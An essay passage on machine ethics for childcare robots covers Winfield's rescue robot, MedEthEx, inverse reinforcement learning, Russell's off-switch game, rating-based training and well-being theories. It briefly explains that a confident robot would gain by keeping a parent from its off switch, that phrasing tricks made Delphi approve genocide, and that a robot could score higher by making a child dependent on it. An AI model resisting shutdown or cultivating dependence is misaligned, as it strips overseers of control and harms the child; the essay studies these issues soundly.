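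The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, so that A had two robots to rescue at almost the same moment. In a blog post of the same title, Winfield (2014) reports that in 33 runs, A rescued one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it always had time to rescue at least one. The videos showed that A failed because it would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other, turn towards that one, and lose too much time. It did better when one robot set off slightly earlier or from a slightly different place, because A then detected one danger first and was already on its way.

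The dithering made the experiment famous, but it is weak evidence against rules. Winfield's team had deliberately not told A which robot to save, partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should make such a rule. They could have stopped the dithering by making A finish one rescue before starting another. Asimov also gives robots a way to break ties, a random element, in *The Robots of Dawn*. It would be harder to write a good rule for choosing between Ruby, who is wobbling on the fifth rung, and her little brother, who is running towards an open gate.

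A more serious limitation is that nothing good can come of falling into the hole, so A never had to consider whether H would gain anything from going near the edge. If A's programmers had replaced the hole with the climbing frame, A would have intercepted Ruby before she reached the first rung. This leaves aside whether a robot should ever physically stop a child.

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield asked how ethical the robot was. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had told him that it could attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action, which is a much weaker claim than saying it could choose the right action overall. Sharkey describes a later experiment in which Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst programmed a robot to point a human stand-in towards the correct target of two. By changing a single line of code, they also made a competitive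 version, which reached the correct target first, and an aggressive version, which sent the stand-in the wrong way.

### Putting numbers on duties

Winfield's robot considered only danger. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid doing harm and develop their own abilities. He called these duties *prima facie*, meaning each binds us unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross thought the duty not to harm was generally stronger than the duty to do good, but he otherwise left people to judge which duty was stronger in a particular case.

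*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an attempt by a philosopher and two computer scientists to replace that judgement with a procedure. They began with a simple program called Jeremy, which follows Jeremy Bentham in choosing the action that produces the most pleasure. A user enters how pleasant or unpleasant each action would be for each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely that is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results. If Ruby would very probably love the climb (2 × 0.8) and her father might be a little anxious (−1 × 0.5), the climb scores 1.1. If calling her down would very probably make her a little unhappy (−1 × 0.8) and her father a little happier (1 × 0.8), it scores 0, so Jeremy would choose the climb. But Jeremy accepts only one estimate per person for each action, so a user who enters Ruby's likely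 enjoyment cannot also enter the small chance that she breaks her arm. The inventors' own reason for moving on from Jeremy was that maximising pleasure could justify killing one person to save five.

Their next program, MedEthEx, advises a health worker whose adult patient has refused treatment. She can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program compares these options on three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy, or right to choose. Each option gets a value for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

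The team trained it on four cases where ethicists agreed on the answer. From these it learned four clauses for deciding whether one action is better than another. To apply them, one subtracts the second action's values from the first's. The first action is better if, in at least one row of this table, each number is no larger than the corresponding difference. A difference can't be lower than −4, so a −4 in the table imposes no condition.

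| Clause | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free refusal | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Small stakes | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Harm | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| Large benefit | −4 | 3 | −2 |

In one of the training cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-held religious beliefs. Trying again to persuade him gets +2 for preventing harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his refusal gets −2, −2 and +2. Subtracting the first set of values from the second gives −4, −4 and 3, which satisfies the free-refusal clause. Subtracting the other way gives 4, 4 and −3, which satisfies no clause, so the health worker should accept his decision.

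Now suppose he refuses because he has heard a false rumour about the antibiotic. His choice is no longer fully autonomous, so accepting it gets only +1 for autonomy. The differences in favour of trying again become 4, 4 and −2, which satisfies the harm clause. No clause now favours accepting, so the health worker should try again. This case was not among the four used in training, and the answer seems right.

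The full principle, as Anderson and colleagues state it, is that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any harm or the loss of a large benefit. Three duties and two actions allow only 18 possible cases, and the principle covers them all. When the refusal is fully autonomous, harm and benefit make no difference, however large they are, so the principle does more than add up the duties. McDowell thought that moral considerations sometimes work like this, with one *silencing* another rather than just outweighing it.

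The principle works less well on the playground, which it wasn't designed for. The robot can call Ruby down or let her climb. Suppose that calling her down would probably prevent a bruise (+1 against −1), that climbing would do her some good (−1 against +1), and that a five-year-old's choice is never fully autonomous (−1 against +1). The differences in favour of calling her down are 2, −2 and −2. These satisfy the harm clause, so the robot would call her down from this climb and from every other climb on which she was likely to get a bruise.

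If the climb would benefit her greatly, as on the fifth rung, the differences for calling her down become 2, −4 and −2. Calling her down still satisfies the harm clause, but letting her climb, with differences of −2, 4 and 2, now satisfies the large-benefit clause. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other.

The contradiction arose because the program was never trained on a case in which preventing harm and doing good conflicted. In all 18 medical cases, a treatment that prevents harm never makes the patient worse off. The learning method assumed that its clauses also held when the two conflicted, until a counterexample appeared. Anderson and colleagues expected to refine the principle as new cases came up, and one more training case would probably repair this fault. But somebody would have to notice that the case was needed, as with the engineer's list of exceptions.

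Somebody also has to supply the numbers. MedEthEx gets them by asking the health worker questions that ethicists helped to prepare. On the playground, most of the skill lies in recognizing that today's climb is worth +2 when yesterday's was worth nothing. The robot would have to recognize this before it could use the clauses.

The Andersons later used the same principle in EthEl, a system that decides when to remind an elderly patient to take her medicine and when to tell a doctor that she has refused. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general program that works out principles for any field through dialogue with ethicists. In one test, ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions (about 88 per cent).

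All of these systems need experts who already agree. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) covers what happens when they don't. It models four theories and applies them to a runaway train that will kill five people unless a computer diverts it towards one. The utilitarian model, which aims at the greatest overall satisfaction, diverted the train. The egoist model, acting for the railway company, also diverted it, because five deaths would make a worse headline. The models based on Immanuel Kant and on the Ten Commandments did not. Rautenbach and Keet want machines that can switch between theories according to the people they act for. Somebody would still have to choose the theory for a childcare robot, and Ruby's parents might disagree about which to use.

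### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that some machines face a limit that no extra rules or training could remove. His argument relies on a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936, that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish or run for ever. Suppose there were a checker that could do this. Someone could then write a program that ran the checker on itself and did the opposite of what was predicted, running for ever if the checker predicted it would finish and stopping if the checker predicted it would not. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

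Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned its moral commitments from data. After it locks on to an airbase, civilians gather beside the target. The drone will abort if it works out that it should, but its reasoning might never finish, and then it would bomb the base without having decided to. Passamonti says that, because of Turing's theorem, nobody could build a "Moral Checking Machine" to guarantee that the drone will reach a decision. He holds that a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time, and concludes that such a drone is not a moral agent. He limits this conclusion to machines that learn their values, and suggests that machines with programmed rules might be more predictable.

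The theorem is correct but proves less than Passamonti needs. It rules out a single checker that can tell whether every program will finish, but engineers can still prove that a particular program will. To compare two actions, MedEthEx checks at most four clauses with three numbers each, in both directions, for a maximum of 24 comparisons. Winfield's robot simulated a fixed number of actions for a fixed time. A learning system can also have a time limit, with a default action for when time runs out. Passamonti's drone bombs the base at that point only because somebody made bombing the default. If a robot had not decided what to do about Ruby within a second, it could move under the frame and ring her father.

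Finishing a calculation is also not enough. Winfield's robot completed a new one every half-second and still rescued nobody in 14 runs.

The argument would also threaten human moral judgement. If a computer could in principle simulate human reasoning, Turing's theorem applies to people too, and nobody could build a checker to guarantee that every person will reach a decision in every situation. If no computer could simulate it, that would be an important difference between people and machines, but the claim needs its own argument. Passamonti says that a human operator would always decide, even if the decision was to carry on. But people do freeze, and a father who freezes when he sees Ruby slip is still a moral agent, so moral agency does not require a guarantee of reaching a decision every time.

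### What fixed rules do well

Charisi and colleagues think that programmed rules work best in limited settings where designers can predict the circumstances. The designers can then debate the rules and verify that the machine will follow them before anyone uses it. They can also let customers adjust some settings while making sure that no adjustment breaks a more important rule, a protection the stair alarm lacked.

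Childcare already relies on many fixed rules. A nursery in England, for example, must have at least one member of staff for every three children under two. An inspector can check this by counting, and a manager who is short of staff cannot claim an exception because the babies are calm that day. A good nursery worker may well be able to look after four babies safely on some afternoons, but the rule forbids it because managers under pressure would make that judgement too often. Nurseries must also supervise children adequately, however, and a staffing ratio cannot specify how closely to watch a child on a climbing frame.

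A fixed rule is most useful when it is easy to tell whether it applies and when following it unnecessarily does little harm. If Ruby has a severe nut allergy, "never give her nuts" is better than judging each food separately, since the worst it can do is deprive her of a biscuit that would have been safe. "Never let her climb above 1.2 metres" is just as easy to apply, but it would restrict her play on most visits to the playground.

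Parents also have reason to want some rules even from a carer with excellent judgement. The philosopher Brad Hooker argues that it would be hard to trust people who recognised no moral principles, because we could not predict what they would do. Ruby's mother, for example, would want a new babysitter to rule out ever leaving Ruby alone in the park, rather than decide case by case.

Some rules make it safer to rely on judgement. The European standard for playground equipment limits fall height to three metres and requires a surface that absorbs the impact. Because the designers of the climbing frame followed it, Ruby is less likely to be seriously hurt if whoever is looking after her wrongly decides that she can manage the fifth rung.

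## Can a robot learn moral judgement from examples and feedback?

Ruby's babysitter learned to judge the fifth rung by watching plenty of children on climbing frames and hearing from other adults when she was fussing. If a robot could learn in a similar way, nobody would have to write down every exception in advance.

Wendell Wallach, a bioethics scholar at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen call learning moral judgement from examples and feedback "bottom-up" design. Wallach (2009) explains in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that top-down design starts from a rule, standard or theory, such as Asimov's laws or the Ten Commandments. In bottom-up design, the machine tries various actions and learns from the rewards people give for praiseworthy ones, without anyone stating the rules. Many systems mix the two. MedEthEx, for example, derived its clauses from cases, but its makers chose the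 duties.

*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* recommends top-down design where ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. Whether to give Ruby nuts is one such question. For harder questions, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, suggest that the most feasible approach might be to imitate how children develop a sense of morality, but they caution that this process doesn't reliably produce good people.

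### Learning from stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, tried to teach machines with stories, because stories convey a culture's values without stating them. *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) tests the idea in Pharmacy World, a small simulated town where a character has to bring strong drugs home. If the character's only reward is for getting the drugs, the quickest method is to steal them.

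Harrison and Riedl charted how a character should buy drugs, including visiting a doctor or clinic, going to the bank and making the purchase. The chart generates 213 variants of the story. The character earned points for each step that continued one of them, with more points for steps that appear in more variants. It lost a point for any other step. After 200,000 practice runs, the character paid for the drugs. When neither the clinic nor the doctor gave it a prescription, it bought weaker drugs and went home.

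The researchers drew the chart by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine can extract values from stories people actually tell. Scoring steps by how often they appear is also risky, because storytellers leave out whatever is too obvious to mention. Of a hundred stories about babysitting, many would probably mention pizza, but hardly any would mention that the babysitter stayed with the baby during its bath. The character avoided theft only because theft scored badly, and the program did not represent the pharmacist's loss.

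### Learning from what people do

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the machine works out how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes a person's behaviour and works out what reward would best explain it, and so what the person seems to value.

Suppose a robot spends a month in the home of six-year-old Omar, whose two older cousins visit most afternoons, and watches how Omar's father supervises the children. It starts with two equally likely guesses, that he mainly wants quiet or that he mainly wants the children to treat each other well. One afternoon they play a deafening but happy game and he lets them carry on. Say a father who wanted quiet would do that one time in ten, and one who cared how they treated each other would do it nine times in ten. The odds in favour of the second guess then rise from 1:1 to 9:1, and another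 afternoon like it would raise them to 81:1.

But perhaps he was wearing headphones, in which case the robot has drawn a conclusion about his values from an oversight. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour always fits many combinations of values and mistakes, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right one. Someone therefore has to tell the robot something about how people make mistakes.

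Some norms also depend on what happened earlier. For example, whether it is fair for the eldest cousin to be the monster again depends on who was the monster last time. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reports an argument by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz that inverse reinforcement learning cannot pick up such norms by itself unless its description of each moment includes enough of the past. A robot that considered only the current scene might never learn to take turns, however long it watched the boys play.

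### Why a robot should be unsure

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to develop inverse reinforcement learning, builds on it in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes three principles for machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

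The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this argument formally in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). For example, the robot in Omar's house might think the cousins are playing too roughly and be about to send them home. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that Omar's father wants this, which would be worth 5 points, and a 40 per cent chance that it is a bad mistake, which would be worth −5. On average, sending them home is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, and doing nothing is worth 0.

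Now suppose the father can reach the off switch. If the robot leaves the decision to him, it gets 5 points when the plan is good and 0 when he stops a bad one, for an average of 3. Acting alone averages 1, so the robot should let him decide. A robot that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by deferring. If it also expected him to press the switch by mistake one time in ten, deferring would be worth 4.5 points and going ahead would be worth 5, so it would do better to keep him away from the switch. The unsure robot should still defer to a father who makes that many mistakes, because deferring would average 2.5 points, which is more than it would get by acting alone.

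The stair alarm that fell silent lacked this uncertainty, because its software counted every swipe as proof that the mother didn't want the warning. A robot built on Russell's principles would have allowed that she might have dismissed the alert because she was holding her son's hand, and it could have asked her.

Deferring is only worthwhile, though, if the person controlling the switch is a better judge than the robot. Omar might press it because it is bath time, and a six-year-old's choices are weak evidence of his interests. Being unsure also doesn't help if none of the robot's guesses is right. If every guess it started with was about how much noise Omar's father likes, a month of watching him would make it very confident in one of them, even if he was reacting to something else.

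### Learning from ratings

People can also tell a machine what they think of an act. In 2021, Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model they had trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. A user typed in an act and Delphi predicted how people would judge it. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

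That is better than a simple list of forbidden acts could do. But visitors to Delphi's website soon found phrases that made it fail. It approved of genocide, for instance, if the question added that this would make everybody happy. Presumably, making people happy nearly always counted in an act's favour in the examples it had learned from. Delphi is now mainly of historical interest, but any model that has learned which words tend to go with approval will do well only until somebody combines them in an unusual way.

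Companies now use ratings to shape general-purpose language models. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, and a second model is trained to give each reply a score that predicts their choices. In the usual version, if one reply scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), so a one-point lead gives a chance of about 73 per cent. The company then adjusts the language model to produce replies that score highly. The score is a proxy for wisdom based on raters' approval, and raters may approve of a reply that only sounds wise.

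Parents will also eventually stop rating a robot's behaviour. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated learners whose caregiver stopped giving feedback. A learner could lose its good habits once the approval ended, but it kept them if it had first learned to predict the caregiver's approval and to reward itself accordingly. The result is rather hopeful, although such a learner would presumably keep the caregiver's mistakes too.

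### Training from written principles

Another approach gives the model reasons as well as verdicts to learn from. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, introduced a version of it in 2022. The model drafts a reply, criticises the draft using a written principle and rewrites it, and the company trains the model on the rewritten replies. A model then compares pairs of replies against the principles, doing much of the work that human raters would otherwise do.

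In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer document called Claude's constitution. Claude uses the text to produce training material, such as conversations where the principles matter and rankings of possible replies. The document has a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anybody make biological weapons. In the rest of it, Anthropic mostly explains its reasoning and asks Claude to use judgement, because rules cannot anticipate every situation.

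Anthropic also argues that if a company trains a model always to recommend professional help when someone is upset, even when this does the person no good, the model may learn more broadly to protect itself at the expense of the person it is talking to. Similarly, a robot trained to fetch an adult every time Omar cried might start handing every difficulty to an adult, including the ones he only wanted to talk about.

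This method combines top-down and bottom-up design, since people write the principles and the model learns from examples how to apply them. It seems the most promising method so far for handling the exceptions that Ruby's engineer couldn't. But publishing a document doesn't show how well a model follows it. This document is also mainly about conversation and work on a computer, and Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults.

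### How good the answers are

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies comparing language models with people. In the first, participants rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. The second used 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

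An earlier study using the same column, Terwiesch and Meincke's *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (2023), found no significant difference in how useful people judged Appiah's and GPT-4's advice to be. The judges were people recruited online, business students and a panel of experts. When they had to choose, the online group preferred GPT-4's advice about 60 per cent of the time, while the students and experts had no clear preference.

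Dillion's participants reported how good the advice seemed, hence "perceived" in the title, and a reader can easily prefer advice that is fluent, patient and tactful. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them, and the adults rated GPT-4's higher than those by university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes this to style. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also advised caution, because the questions people send to *The Ethicist* are so difficult. It is hard to say what a high rating measures when a question has no agreed answer.

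Agreement with ordinary people is easier to check, though the usual statistic, correlation, can mislead. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' predictions correlated highly with the average human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. Correlation doesn't detect this kind of error. If people rate four acts 2, 4, 6 and 8 and a model predicts 0, 3, 7 and 10, the correlation is above 0.99 even though every prediction is wrong. A robot with this flaw would correctly rank snatching a toy as worse than forgetting to say thank you, but it might treat the snatching as an outrage.

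Good judgement should also stay the same when a question is reworded. In 2023, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reported that ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers phrased the question. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested later models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so a model might advise against doing something when asked whether to do it, and against refraining when asked whether to refrain. The human participants did not have this bias. The models also showed it in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, and the researchers concluded that it probably came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

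Newer models have replaced all of these, so the studies don't show how often a robot sold today would contradict itself. But they do suggest an easy test, in which a maker asks the robot the same question about Omar in a hundred different ways and counts how often its answer changes.

Somebody still has to decide which changes to a case shouldn't affect the robot's advice. If the advice changes when Omar becomes Olivia, that is almost certainly a fault, but it should change if he becomes sixteen. Other cases are less clear. In *A moral Turing test*, two older OpenAI models were less willing to sacrifice someone by pushing him to his death than by redirecting a trolley, as people tend to be. Some philosophers consider this inconsistent, while others think pushing a man is worse.

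### Noticing that there is a question

It is half past four and the cousins are chasing Omar round the kitchen. Music is playing and a dog is barking. Everyone was laughing at first, but Omar has stopped, and he has twice gone to stand next to the fridge, where his father usually is.

All the studies of moral advice described above began with a written question, so they test what a model does after somebody has noticed a problem and decided which details matter. Any current language model would give a sensible answer to "Two older boys keep chasing a six-year-old who wants them to stop. Should an adult step in?" But whoever typed that had already done the difficult part, which was to notice that Omar wasn't enjoying himself any more, realise that this mattered more than the music or the dog, and leave everything else out.

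In 2009, Wallach asked what sensors a robot would need, how it would combine their information into an adequate picture of the situation, and how it would recognise the challenges it had to deliberate about. Some models can now describe much of what happens in a video, but answering a question about a clip is a different task from watching all afternoon and recognising when something needs deliberation.

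A robot that watches a child all afternoon must also raise very few false alarms. If it assesses the room every ten seconds for four hours, it makes 1,440 assessments. If it wrongly detects a problem in only 1 per cent of them, it will interrupt about fourteen times without cause, in an afternoon when Omar may have needed it once. His father would soon turn it off, or teach it to keep quiet, like the mother with the stair alarm. To find out whether the robot could do this job, its maker would have to run it for whole afternoons without prompting it, and count both the problems it missed and the times it interfered needlessly.

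### Whose norms

Omar's father and his aunt, the cousins' mother, both correct the robot. His father thinks boys should sort out their own quarrels and that a boy who is hit may hit back, but his aunt thinks nobody should hit anyone.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx needs one definite answer for each training case, so it could not have learned from two people who disagreed. A language model can learn from people who disagree, but their disagreement may be lost. If 55 out of 100 raters think it is acceptable for Omar to hit back, a model that always gives the likeliest verdict will agree with them every time, and the view of the other 45 will not show in its answers. Learning from stories has the same difficulty. When the interviewer in Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016) suggested that Riedl was putting his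 own values into the robot, he answered that the values came from whoever was chosen to tell the stories.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but their views differ about using force to defend one's honour or on the orders of an authority. A maker could reasonably set the shared judgements for every robot and let each family adjust the rest within limits. That would suit households whose views differ from each other's, but it wouldn't help Omar's, where the adults disagree among themselves.

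More data won't settle this either, because the father and his sister don't disagree about any fact the robot could observe. A babysitter would find out who is in charge that afternoon, follow that person's wishes unless they were harmful, and tell them both that they needed to talk. A robot could do the same, but it would need to keep track of who gave each correction and what authority that person has over each child. A system that adds up approval from everybody in the house loses that information.

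### Whether it amounts to understanding

In *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, tells Falk that he thinks language models already reason about morality far better than the average person. This is not absurd on some accounts of understanding. In writing, current models can do much of what Alison Hills's account requires, such as explaining in their own words why an act is wrong.

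Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a higher standard. To have an ethics of its own, a machine would have to work out which principles to live by, intend to do right because of them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Lu argues that current language models don't meet this standard because they produce moral sentences without deriving their own principles, and when feedback changes their answers, they are only learning to earn more reward. But Lu thinks a future system might qualify, and compares it with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Professionals studied and adopted strategies that AlphaGo found, so it seems grudging to insist that it had no insight into the game.

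The comparison with Go is a little too generous to the machine, because everyone agrees who has won a game of Go, so a strange move that keeps winning must be a good one. If a childcare robot arrived at a strange new view about when children should be left to cry, there would be no final score to show whether this was an insight or a malfunction. Lu's standard may also be too high for people to meet. Omar's aunt got her view about hitting from her mother and has never derived it from anything, but she still understands why it is wrong to hit him.

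Her understanding operates even when nobody has asked her a question, and a model's written answers can't show that the model's does too. People who answer such questions well usually also notice the problem unprompted, so a parent who hears a babysitter talk sensibly about teasing can fairly expect her to spot it. Machines have no such track record. It would be better evidence if the robot, in the kitchen at half past four, turned the music down, asked Omar whether he was still having fun, and left the boys alone if he was.

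## Why might a robot that maximises a child's happiness now fail the child later?

A robot that noticed everything in Omar's kitchen would still need a goal. The obvious goal for a childcare robot is to make the child happy, and the easiest kind to build pursues happiness minute by minute. Four-year-old Nell has a robot like this. She laughs when it agrees to a second cartoon at bedtime and cries when it refuses, so it agrees every night.

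Few parents would keep a babysitter who did this, because it neglects Nell's long-term interests. Her long-term interests are whatever makes her whole life go well, including her health, abilities, relationships and choices as an adult. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and some of their disagreements would affect how an engineer should build the robot.

### Three accounts of a good life

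Hedonism is one of the three kinds of theory of well-being that Derek Parfit distinguished in 1984. Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. They count the pleasure in the whole life, so an hour of it at seventy matters as much as an hour tonight. The second cartoon gives Nell ten minutes of pleasure and a tearful morning, and a year of late nights would harm her far more than one such morning. A hedonist would therefore accept happiness as the robot's goal but object that the robot counts only tonight's happiness.

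On desire-based theories, a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Nell wants the cartoon, but she doesn't yet have most of the desires she will ever have. Many desire theorists also count only what someone would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly. This is hard to apply to Nell, who is four, because if she understood what lack of sleep does and could weigh it against a cartoon, she would no longer be much like a four-year-old. Her later desires will also depend on her upbringing. If she learned to want little except the robot's company, she could easily get most of what she wanted.

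Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has a similar list of ten central human capabilities, though hers concerns what people are free to do and be. Pearson and Borenstein (2011), in *The Intervention of Robot Caregivers and the Cultivation of Children’s Capability*, apply her list to robots that look after children with impairments. Play is one of the ten, and they value it both for its own sake and as practice, because a child at play can make choices and see the results without much danger. Nussbaum also thinks adults should require children to do what will make them literate and healthy, which sometimes means overruling them. The usual objection to objective-list theories is that somebody has to choose what goes on the list, and a parent might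 add something like the violin because he values it himself.

Under all three theories, the robot should refuse the second cartoon on most nights. The theories differ more about a robot that does too much for a child, a worry Pearson and Borenstein also raise. Suppose the robot settles every quarrel Nell has with her friends, and she grows up contented but unable to settle one herself. A hedonist would have little objection if a robot will always be there to do it for her. An objective-list theorist would say that Nell has missed something important, even if she never notices.

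### Keeping the future open

In a 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have rights that protect the adults they will become. Some rights, such as the right to practise a religion, belong only to people who can choose for themselves. A child can't exercise them yet, but Feinberg thought that adults could violate them in advance. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old baby's right to walk down the pavement. The baby can't walk yet, but anyone who cut off his legs would already have violated that right. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust" because others must save them for the child until he grows up. Together they make up the right to an open future.

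A robot could close off some of a child's options much less dramatically. If it read every story and label aloud so promptly that Nell never bothered to learn to read, she would have hardly any chance of training as a nurse at eighteen, even though she would have the right to.

Feinberg was unclear about how open a child's future has to be. He sometimes wrote that a child should reach adulthood with "as many open opportunities as possible", and sometimes only that "key options" should remain. Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro objected to the more demanding version. They argued that there may be no way to count a person's options, and that some good lives require closing off others, as when a gifted young musician practises so much that she can't prepare for other careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children’s Rights* adds that a child is hardly harmed by missing the chance of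 a solo career on every instrument in the orchestra.

In 2003, Claudia Mills criticised the idea that parents should keep a child's options open. She argued that some options are worthless or wicked, so having more isn't always better. She also doubted that parents could keep the valuable ones open by letting a child try each one briefly. A girl who visits a mosque one week and a synagogue the next learns something about both, but not what it is like to belong to either.

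Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, argues that Feinberg's reasoning fails even if we ignore these difficulties. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may borrow it, even though he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A baby is not yet making such decisions, so her future right to make them doesn't by itself restrict what adults may do today. Millum finds it plausible that adults owe children a reasonable range of skills and options, but then something other than the right to an open future has to determine which ones. Millum concludes that the child's interests and other, uncontroversial rights can justify every sound claim people make in the name of that right.

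That seems correct, and it matters for design, because a robot told to maximise Nell's options would keep signing her up for activities such as bassoon lessons. But Feinberg did identify losses that deserve extra weight because they are hard to reverse. Nell can recover from one late night by the weekend, whereas some skills are very hard to acquire after childhood.

Concern for the later adult can also go too far. Anca Gheaus and other philosophers argue that childhood has goods of its own, such as carefree imaginative play, which are worth having whatever they lead to. If Nell spends an afternoon pretending the kitchen table is a submarine, that can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve her exam results. Carers have little reason to make childhood less enjoyable even if it is bad for children on balance, as Sarah Hannan argues, because they are vulnerable, reason poorly and live under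 other people's control.

The strongest evidence that a child's present happiness matters in itself, and not only as preparation for adulthood, comes from children who will not grow up. Pearson and Borenstein observe that teaching a child with a fatal illness to manage money makes little sense, but that her carers should still make the most of every chance to improve her life.

### A bedtime in numbers

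The robot's objective should therefore include Nell's happiness tonight and on later days. An engineer could try to write this down as a simple model, here with invented numbers. If the robot gives in and plays the cartoon, Nell's happiness scores 10 today and gains nothing on later days. If it refuses, she cries and then quite enjoys a story, which scores 4 today. She also sleeps better and argues less at bedtime, which adds 1 point on each of the next 30 days.

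A robot that counts only today compares 10 with 4 and gives in. To make it look ahead, the engineer can choose a discount factor *g*, a number between 0 and 1 by which the robot multiplies a score once for each day of delay. If *g* is 0.9, a point tomorrow is worth 0.9 today and a point the day after is worth 0.81. Holding firm then has a total of

4 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*³⁰.

This total exceeds 10 when *g* is above about 0.86. When *g* is 0.9, the total is about 12.6, so the robot turns off the screen and reads the story.

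The engineer might stop there, but the robot could also refuse the cartoon and hum a tune that nobody else knows, every night, until Nell could not fall asleep without it. She would be fairly happy tonight, scoring 6, and delighted to see the robot each evening afterwards, scoring 1.5 a day.

| What the robot does | Today | Each of the next 30 days | Total when *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in | 10 | 0 | 10 |
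| Holds firm | 4 | 1 | 12.6 |
| Makes Nell dependent on it | 6 | 1.5 | 18.9 |

Encouraging dependence scores higher than holding firm today and on every later day, so no value of *g* would make the robot hold firm. The robot gives in when *g* is below about 0.73 and encourages dependence when it is above that. Raising *g* stops the robot from ignoring later days, but a robot with the wrong objective can plan for those days carefully and still do harm. Here the score leaves out the nights when Nell lies awake at her grandmother's house and what happens to her if the maker stops supporting the robot.

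The engineer could subtract three-quarters of a point for each later day on which Nell depended on the robot. At a *g* of 0.9, dependence would then score about 12.5, slightly less than holding firm. But the three-quarters would be a guess, and if he guessed half a point instead, dependence would still score higher. He also can't forbid every kind of dependence, because small children depend on their parents at bedtime, usually without harm.

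A daily discount is also a strange way to value a childhood. If *g* is 0.9, a point a year from now is worth practically nothing today, so the robot would ignore whether Nell learned to read. For a point ten years away to count half as much as one today, *g* would have to be about 0.9998. A hedonist who thinks that pleasure matters equally whenever it comes would set *g* at 1, and would then have to try to predict an entire life.

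### Smiles, minutes and thumbs

The points in the model stood for happiness, which a robot cannot measure directly. A real robot would need a measurable proxy, such as smiles or minutes of play.

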